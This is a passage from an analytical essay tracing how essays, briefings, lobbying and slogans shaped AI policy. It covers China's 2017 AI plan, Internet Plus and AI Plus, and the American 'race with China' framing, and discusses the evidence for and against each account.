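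Press coverage may also draw lawmakers' attention to AI. *New York Times* coverage of AI predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to innovation, though less consistently than public tweets did. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) used fictional news reports to test how Dutch and Swiss politicians respond to the press. The politicians were more inclined to act on negative coverage. Dutch politicians responded to reports on issues they specialised in, while Swiss politicians were more likely to respond when a report suited their party's profile. The influence of a news story about AI may therefore depend on the electoral system and on which lawmakers read it.

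CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If the same is true of AI policy, state legislators could adopt a phrase from a president even if no essay or company had persuaded them.

*Looking through a policy window*, a study of the US federal agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics had "remarkable success" in getting attention for social and ethical questions, but only partial success in changing policy. Ethics became an added layer on a traditional strategy of pursuing economic and geopolitical goals.

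### Briefings by staff and lobbyists

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used a measure closer to commitment, which was whether legislators cosponsored a bill by publicly adding their names in support. He studied the lower house of an unnamed southern state, where he was an unpaid intern for the legislature's veterans caucus. In 2015 he researched 16 bills about veterans and offered each of 76 legislators a briefing on four of them, chosen at random. The briefings covered the problem, the cost and the changes each bill would make to the law.

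Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of those they were not, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, about 1 to 10 points). In the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer said that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one to cosponsor a bill. He later repeated the experiment and pooled the results. Legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague also became more likely to cosponsor, and the effect on them was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the colleague. So information about a bill can reach people who never met its source, which would make influence on a national strategy harder to trace.

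One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor fixed after the briefings. Support for that bill was about 16 percentage points lower among briefed legislators, both in cosponsorship and in the final vote. This is some evidence that the legislators took in what the briefing said and were not just responding to the attention, but it is suggestive at best because Zelizer picked out this bill only after the experiment.

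The briefings mainly affected legislators who had often supported the same sponsor's other bills. Legislators who were unlikely to support the bills "were not convinced of their merits", according to Zelizer's article *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from justification, because a briefing that gets a sympathetic legislator to sign a bill has influenced that legislator without converting an opponent. An essay could influence a national strategy in the same way, by giving officials a reason to act on something they already favoured.

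Even a bill that gains cosponsors may not become law. Only six of the 16 bills reached the floor. One would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer, and Zelizer thinks it probably failed because it would have cost at least $200,000 a year. The bills were also obscure and fairly uncontroversial. Legislators know much more about contested issues, so Zelizer cautions against expecting information on those issues to spread as easily between colleagues.

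In 2016 Zelizer returned to the same legislature to test whether it mattered who gave the briefing. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports that some members were briefed by a legislative staffer and others were given the same information by a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran. Members supported 26.7 percent of bills after a briefing from the staffer, 13.5 percent after one from the advocate and 16.3 percent with no briefing. But by chance the staffer had been given more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the staffer's briefings raised support by an estimated 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1. That estimate is too imprecise to show that the staffer had any effect in this experiment, let alone that legislators trust staff more than advocates.

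The evidence that the lobbyists failed is more consistent. In three further experiments in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges emailed research to about 200 legislators at a time and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. Public support was never higher among the legislators who received the research than among those who did not. Across all four experiments, the estimates make it unlikely that the lobbyists' information raised support by even three percentage points.

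This is evidence against the idea that companies influence AI policy by giving legislators research once a proposal is nearly finished. It is much weaker evidence about capture because, as Camp and colleagues point out, lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they help to set the agenda or draft particular provisions. Those are the stages at which a company could get its wording into a national strategy. Lobbyists also do more than send research. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building.

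### Op-eds and informed readers

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested whether a single essay can change people's minds. They used real opinion pieces from outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, all arguing for libertarian positions, including a flat income tax and private health care for veterans. One sample had 3,571 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The other had 2,181 professionals, including journalists, think tank scholars, lobbyists, and congressional and state legislative staff. Each person was randomly assigned to read one piece or none, and then answered the same policy questions.

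The pieces moved opinion in the direction their authors wanted. *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a list of corrections to the paper, gives an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations in the online sample and 0.28 among the professionals. An effect of 0.28 would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 61st percentile. Among the professionals, effects ranged from 0.57 for a defence of Wall Street to a statistically insignificant 0.10 for the flat tax. In the online sample, about half the effect remained after ten days, and most of that lasted at least a month. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the authors' views, though Republicans moved further in the online sample.

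This supports one part of the persuasion account, that well-informed people who work in politics can change their opinions after reading an essay. But only about 7 percent of the professionals on the researchers' mailing list completed the survey, and people willing to take part may be more open to new arguments. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato paid the online participants, and its scholars wrote four of the five pieces, but it had agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

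The researchers also showed every reader the essay and asked for an opinion straight afterwards. An official drafting a national strategy may never see an essay, or may read it alongside briefings that argue the opposite. The official may also agree with the essay and still leave its ideas out because the finance ministry objects. Coppock and colleagues recorded opinions but did not track whether the essay affected the work of any congressional staff.

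## China's AI plans: an engineer's article and an executive's proposal

Only documents and testimony can show how an idea got into a government plan, and two Chinese cases offer some of both. In one, an engineer's list of research fields reappeared in the national AI plan of 2017. In the other, a slogan that a technology executive promoted in 2015 became the model for the government's main AI policy in 2025.

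### Pan Yunhe's five categories

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's best-known goal, which alarmed many people in Washington, was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Less than seven months earlier, Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who worked on computer-aided design, had published an article in the journal *Engineering* about where AI research should go.

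Pan (2016) argued in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* that earlier AI projects had failed because they didn't fit the information available at the time. For example, engineers in the 1980s tried to type all of human common sense into a database called Cyc, which search engines later overtook. By 2016 the internet, cheap sensors and huge stores of data had created a new environment, and Pan thought AI research should reorganise around it. He proposed five fields and urged China to plan for them as soon as possible.

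All five are in the plan, as a translation by the research project DigiChina shows.

| Pan's article | The plan's goals for 2020 | The plan's list of basic theories |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Big data intelligence | First of eight |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Swarm intelligence | Fourth |
| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-medium intelligence | Second |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Hybrid enhanced intelligence | Third |
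| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Autonomous intelligence systems | Fifth |

The other three theories on the plan's list are advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing.

Big data and autonomous machines could have appeared in almost any AI plan in 2017, so those two matches mean little. "Cross-media intelligence" is a much more unusual term. Pan used the term for software that combines text, images, sound and video, and credited the idea behind it to Chinese scientists, citing a 2008 paper he co-wrote.

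Crowd intelligence is also a closer match than the English wording suggests. The passages in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) describe large numbers of people collaborating over the internet, although "swarm" makes most readers think of drones. Pan meant the same thing, and one of his examples was EyeWire, an online game in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to map nerve cells in the retina.

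Some of the surrounding prose matches too. Pan defined AI 2.0 as a "new generation of AI" and wrote of social demands "from the macrocosm to the microcosm". The plan has "new generation" in its title and refers to new demands "from the macro to the micro". Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but together they are strong evidence that the two texts are related, though not that the drafters worked from the article.

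### Who drafted the 2017 plan

The day after the plan came out, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told reporters how it had been written (State Council Information Office, 2017). He said that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (elected members of China's national academies) had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016. The central leadership "quickly adopted" the proposal and decided to write a plan. The science ministry, the Academy of Engineering and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, then drafted it under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts took part, including some from companies, and the Academy of Engineering had already done much of the research.

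The leadership therefore appears to have decided to write a plan months before Pan's article came out at the end of December 2016, and Pan's own academy helped to write it. The two documents most likely share text because both came out of the academy's work. Pan's ideas thus reached the plan through something closer to a commission than a published essay, and the plan would probably have been much the same if the article had never appeared. The academy probably did influence the plan's research agenda, because "cross-media intelligence" was a speciality of Pan's circle.

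Li's account is fairly good evidence for this because it comes from a named official, includes dates, and was given before the plan became famous abroad. However, Li had nothing to lose by praising eminent scientists, and early drafts would be better evidence.

Pan's own role is harder to establish. A bookseller's listing for a later book by Pan credits him with proposing and leading the academy's AI 2.0 project and with "a pivotal role" in drafting the plan, but this is promotional text. The government clearly trusted him afterwards, since in November 2017 the science ministry made him head of a 27-member committee to advise on carrying out the plan. In *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, Murphy counts 17 academicians on it, including Pan, and five people from industry. Murphy found Chinese press reports of only two events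 that the whole committee attended, so the appointment may have been mostly honorary.

The plan also contains much that is not in Pan's article. Pan set no date for China to lead the world in AI and recommended international cooperation. The plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition", calls for closer ties between civilian and military research, and sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. The academicians' influence is easiest to see in the research agenda. The national ambitions may have come from the ministries or the party leadership.

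### AlphaGo and the Obama reports

The academicians may have acted when they did because of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016, four months before their proposal, it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Pan wrote that the result had brought AI "a new wave of global attention".

AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 is less likely to have prompted the plan, because work on it was well under way by then. According to a brief by the Wilson Center (2017), a Washington research institute, the science minister had already announced in March that the plan would come out soon. At most, the match could have made the plan more ambitious.

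Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* relays a *New York Times* interview in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role in the plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment". In the extract from his book that the Asia Society published, however, the phrase describes how people felt in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, so it is not evidence of what the State Council thought.

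Chinese leaders were already interested in AI before the matches. Zhejiang Online's *The next 15 to 20 years will be the age of AI*, a December 2016 interview with the AI researcher Li Deyi, reports that President Xi Jinping had discussed robots and AI with the national academies in 2014. The State Council included AI in a policy in July 2015. AlphaGo therefore looks like one of Kingdon's focusing events. It may have given specialists a good moment to press a proposal, though it did not create the interest in AI.

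The Obama administration's three AI reports cannot have prompted the academicians' proposal, because the first appeared in October 2016, three months after it. They could still have affected the drafting of the plan, which notes that "the world's major developed countries" were issuing AI strategies and calls for China to seize the initiative. This suggests that the drafters felt competitive pressure, but the five research categories did not come from the US government.

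Officials played down the rivalry in public. Li Meng, quoted in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), said the plan met China's own economic and social needs and was not aimed at challenging other countries' standing. The plan itself includes both international rivalry and domestic needs as motives.

New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) argued that the government was following its companies. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in AI well before the plan. In November 2017 officials assigned national projects to these three and to the speech recognition company iFlytek, each in a field where the company was already working. Baidu, for instance, got self-driving cars.

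### From categories to research money

Pan's categories led to spending. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *New Generation AI Major Project: 2020 Application Guide* (2020) lists them as the "five directions" of a national research programme set up to carry out the plan, with a budget of about 560 million yuan that year. The guides for 2021 and 2022 repeat the list word for word, with budgets of 534 million and 472 million yuan. The three budgets total nearly 1.6 billion yuan, or roughly $230 million, which puts the categories on the top step of the four-step scale.

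The slogans around the list did not last as well. The guides for 2020 and 2021 describe a two-step strategy of keeping pace with the leaders and then taking the lead, but the 2022 guide leaves this out. The ministry sorted the 2020 projects under basic theory, shared technologies, sensors and chips, and applications, and did not divide the money by Pan's categories. The categories gave the programme its stated purpose, but they may have had less effect on which projects won grants.

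### Internet Plus

Ma Huateng, the chief executive of the internet company Tencent, was a deputy in China's legislature, the National People's Congress. At its annual session in March 2015, he proposed that the government make "Internet Plus" a national strategy. The phrase meant using the internet to remake older industries such as manufacturing, health care and finance. At the same session, Premier Li Keqiang announced an Internet Plus action plan in the Government Work Report, the premier's yearly statement of priorities.

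Officials spend months drafting the premier's report, so a proposal Ma made at the session itself would have come too late to put the slogan there. Ma had used the phrase in public since 2013 and may have reached the drafters earlier. Others may have too, as Yu Yang, the head of a Chinese market research firm, was already using it in 2012. Tencent stood to gain from the policy, but so did every other large internet company in China. Without testimony from a drafter, the evidence shows only that Ma helped popularize the phrase and had the standing to be heard, not that he gave it to the premier.

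The slogan soon entered government policy. In July 2015 the State Council issued guidelines for Internet Plus, which already covered the use of AI in new services and support for leading AI companies, according to New America's list of Chinese AI policies. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016. The first line of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the plan's purpose as carrying out the Internet Plus guidelines. China therefore had a national AI plan, developed under the slogan Ma promoted, two months before the academicians made their proposal.

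The 2017 plan reflects both routes. It cites the Internet Plus programme as part of China's foundation for AI, and its section on training calls for people who can combine "AI +" with economics, management or law. The phrase "AI +" appeared in this State Council document about seven years before it became the name of a policy.

### AI Plus

"AI Plus" first appeared in the Government Work Report in 2024, according to *Major deployment! The roadmap for China's "AI Plus" is here*, an article on the state-run news site Huanqiu. On 26 August 2025 the government released the State Council's opinions on carrying out AI Plus. Such opinions set goals for ministries and local governments, but they are not laws that a citizen or company could enforce in court.

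The government probably based the new slogan, AI Plus, mainly on its own earlier one, Internet Plus. A day after the release, the party newspaper *People's Daily* carried an article by Zhang and Huo (2025), a Tsinghua University professor and an NDRC official, that linked the two. If Ma influenced the 2024 wording, he did so only through "Internet Plus", which officials had by then used for nine years.

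The opinions set a goal of more than 70 percent of the relevant users adopting new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) lists six areas for action: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The measures Huanqiu describes are mostly practical, such as help with medical diagnosis, AI in phones and cars, and upgrades to city infrastructure.

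On the four-step scale, this is an instruction. Its percentages are less precise than they look, because success will depend on what officials count as adoption. If a phone with a built-in assistant qualifies, they could reach 70 percent largely through ordinary phone sales.

Experts now borrow the government's language as well as supplying it. In China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026), Chen Xiaohong, a member of Pan's academy, said that AI Plus would help to cultivate "new quality productive forces", one of Xi's slogans. A researcher who found that phrase in both an academician's article and a later government plan could easily conclude, wrongly, that the plan had taken it from the article.

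### General AI in Chinese plans

These documents contain little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Pan wrote in 2016 that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years. None of the 2017 plan's goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions AGI, although the plan does express the hope that systems combining people and machines would approach or exceed human intelligence in learning and reflection.

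Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI Plus opinions do not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026 to cover the years to 2030, says in Transformer's translation that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The sentence gives no date, level of capability or preferred method, whereas the adoption goals in AI Plus have dates and percentages.

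The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also looser than the English one. Transformer notes that it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that equals a human mind. A Chinese official who uses the term may not mean what an American executive means by AGI.

Transformer's article argues that China is not racing towards AGI, though some evidence suggests that it is. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. A government could also keep an AGI programme out of its published plans. But a serious state programme would need to concentrate a great deal of computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese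 government to do that. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

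## The "race with China" argument in American policy

Chinese plans contain little about AGI, but many American officials, investors and executives argue as though China were racing the United States to build it. Their main premises are that China has the same goal, that whoever reaches it first will keep a lasting advantage, and that caution could cost the United States its lead. They conclude that the government should fund AI, adopt it quickly and refrain from regulating it. The case for funding does not depend on the premise about caution.

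### Whether China has the same goal

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by the consultancy American Global Strategies in support of President Trump's AI policy, argues for the first premise. It says that the Chinese Communist Party sees winning in AI as part of its quest for national rejuvenation, and that victory would put China in a position to replace the United States as the leading power. As evidence, it cites the party's direction of private companies, its exports of Chinese technology to poorer countries and its cyberattacks.

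*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications that use the term "AI cold war". Some describe a shift in the Chinese military towards "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military experts call AI capabilities "a focal point in major power competition".

This is good evidence of rivalry, but it doesn't show that China is racing to AGI. American companies seem to be investing much more. Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in that year. However, Chan said that American export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese developers back, so they may be spending less mainly because they can't spend more.

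Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. According to Transformer, the prominent scientists Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, spending on data centres is a poor measure of which country is ahead.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it can gain lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea usually depends on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster than the last did.

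The first country to develop superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that such a country could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it.

One objection to the race argument is that leads in AI are short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But even a short lead could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal about five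 years of ordinary progress.

A lead in computing power may also last longer than a lead in models. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Even a large technical lead might not bring dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Other writers expect spies to steal any breakthrough. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the race has no finish line and that the countries that spread AI through their schools, factories and armed forces will gain most.

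The second Trump administration has largely adopted that broader idea of winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Under President Biden, officials who worried about AGI wanted to stop China from reaching it first. Biden officials therefore used the same slogan to support limits on chip sales that Trump officials later used to support wider exports.

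Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that favour racing, if true, also make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments put survival first, a government that saw itself losing would have reason to attack before its rival finished. The race would also raise the risk that people lose control of the technology, and the winner's new power could undermine democracy at home.

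Rendall and colleagues share much of this concern but doubt that a preventive war is likely, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would make the technology safer, because the leading country could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to work on safety, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would accept defeat and Washington would choose to slow down. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. In June 2026, however, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive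 order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

### The cost of caution

Supporters of the third premise think American companies already face too many obstacles. American Global Strategies warns that more AI rules would be a "self-inflicted wound". On this view, companies would have to keep changing how they comply if each state made its own laws, and copyright limits would leave American models with less training data than Chinese ones.

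NIPP (2026), a defence policy think tank, also argues that American courts would hold American companies to an international agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. NIPP compares this with how Germany treated the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union treated arms control. If NIPP is right, any agreed slowdown would help China catch up.

China does regulate its technology companies, though. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points to China's growing body of data protection law and its antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. The institute accepts that officials may not enforce these laws, so the example does more to counter the idea that China has no rules than to answer NIPP.

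*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research it draws on is about environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI may be different, because a few months matter more in a field that changes quickly.

How much a rule slows developers also depends on the rule. A 30-day government assessment delays a release by at most a month, and developers can keep working in the meantime. Many of the delays that American Global Strategies complains about have little to do with AI safety. It wants faster permits for power stations and data centres, and it says the United States makes it too hard for the world's best researchers to come and stay. Someone who fully accepted the race argument would therefore have reason to support more skilled immigration as well as lighter regulation.

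### Counting the framing in the press

The framing was common in the press before it became a regular argument in Washington. *Mainframes*, a paper from the Georgetown research centre CSET, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It looked for any description of AI as a contest between two or more actors, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent", and recorded whether the writer or speaker used the framing to explain events, used it to motivate change, or criticised it.

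The number of articles with a competitive framing grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national plan. According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China emerged in 2017. The earlier peak does not necessarily contradict this, because CSET also counted competition between companies, and some of the early articles may have been about companies competing for engineers or customers.

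Most uses of the framing were explanatory, as one would expect from a news agency, but the share meant to motivate or criticise was rising. In the United States, people in the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the framing to call for change. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments did so most often. Companies and officials were both promoting the race idea, which gives some support to both main accounts of its origin. The sample is narrow, and CSET describes the findings as provisional.

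### The framing from 2017 to 2025

Soon after China released its AI plan in July 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. The article placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race, according to Transformer. Booz Allen sells services to the government, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

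Technology companies began to use the argument against regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his prepared notes, which the AI Now Institute quotes. They included a reply in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook, which was that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The notes show that Facebook had prepared the argument as a defence, though Zuckerberg may also have believed it.

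The language was becoming more military at the same time. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*, which referred to an essay on the dangers of AI by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. They also report that Kissinger's essay led to a White House summit on AI, though they do not explain how. That would be a rare case of an essay prompting government action within months.

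Defence contractors made a related case for spending. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022. Transformer does not show that the testimony led to the contracts or the larger budget request, and military planners had their own reasons to want AI.

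The argument did not always work. The Biden administration took the Chinese threat seriously but did not accept that it should therefore leave American technology companies alone. In July 2021 President Biden signed an order on competition which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition and "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Two months later CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper calling new antitrust bills a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials sent Congress a similar letter. AI Now Institute reports that *Politico* found all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

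In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against AI safety regulation. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. Andreessen took the word "risk", which safety campaigners had been using for what AI itself might do, and applied it to what might happen if the United States held back. This turned the campaigners' main concern into an argument for developing AI faster.

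The evidence that Andreessen's circle had access to the government is stronger than the evidence that his essay changed policy. Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Andreessen co-founded, before joining the White House. "Global dominance" appears in both the essay and the 2025 AI Action Plan, but the phrase is too common to show that the drafters took it from Andreessen. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

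Senators heard the argument directly from industry witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that these witnesses connected American values with the unrestricted development of AI, and that several senators then made the same connection. The order suggests that the witnesses persuaded them, but some senators may already have held this view, since CSET's study had found senators among the most frequent users of competitive language before 2020.

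On 21 January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and a code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order the day before, so the advertisement cannot have caused that decision, and it is unlikely to have shaped the order on AI "dominance" that Trump signed two days after it ran. Wang had a better channel to the administration through Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's leading AI appointees and a former managing director at Scale.

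DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order. Sacks later said the model showed that Trump had been right to do so, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The model probably did not prompt the decision, since it came out that day. Sacks's argument looks like a justification made afterwards, although officials may already have believed that Chinese developers were close behind.

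### The claim that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, has made the best-known case against the framing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. On this view, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

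Ó hÉigeartaigh uses the word "fiction" only for a race to superintelligence and lasting global dominance. He does not deny that the United States and China compete in trade or military technology.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote a longer paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. They posted it as a preprint on 28 April 2026. Liu's article for Transformer, the source for much of the history above, draws on the same research. It argues that technology companies have used the race to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, but accepts that some of the people involved sincerely believe in it.

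Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. This funding gives readers a reason to check the article's case for regulation, but the article also lists CSET and the research organisation RAND, both of which received the foundation's money, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race.

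Companies often used the argument, and many of them stood to gain. The evidence is much weaker on whether officials would have acted differently without them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The official's remark is unusually direct testimony about motive, and it also shows that officials could recognise a pitch.

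### The case that officials reached the view themselves

American security officials had reasons to see China as a rival before most of the technology lobbying took place. He and Heeks date the change in policy to Obama's 2011 "pivot to Asia", and note that the 2017 National Security Strategy called China a "strategic competitor". Biden kept this view despite disagreeing with Trump about much else. Officials could recognise AI's military uses without hearing about them from Facebook, and AI may have become just the latest part of an existing rivalry.

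Officials' private remarks support this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with Biden's senior team had come back to keeping China from getting ahead in AI. The officials told the reporters, in effect, that nothing else mattered. A government that mentioned the race only to justify its decisions would have less reason to stress it in private, though these officials were still talking to journalists. The conversations also do not show where the belief came from.

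In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Trump rejected it the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the president and his allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

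Amodei and Altman had used the race with China to argue for policies they wanted, but Trump did not drop the framing when they asked for a slowdown. If it had survived only because their companies promoted it, their change of position should have weakened it. It could still have begun with them, since people often keep a belief after the person they got it from has abandoned it. Other companies continued to promote the framing. Zuckerberg wrote that August of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

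Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, suggested a third explanation to Transformer. Sacks said that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Officials and lobbyists may have adopted the framing because it already worked on the people whose support they needed. That would explain why it appears in arguments for opposite policies.

Some writers accept the rivalry but reject the conclusions others draw from it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a few companies and the other between the superpowers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that the competition is real but thinks Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding of it. This position is more defensible than calling the whole race a fiction, because there is good evidence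 of military and economic rivalry, though little that China is rushing to build AGI.

### Whether talk of a race could start one

Writers warned early that the race framing might be self-fulfilling. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), drafted in November 2017, examined the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. It argued that the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict, and looked for other ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to work together. In June 2026 the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, published essays with a similar warning (Bennett School, 2026).

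For the rhetoric to cause a race, Chinese officials would have to notice it, conclude that the United States meant to dominate them, and speed up their own work. Americans could then treat the speedup as proof that the rhetoric had been right.

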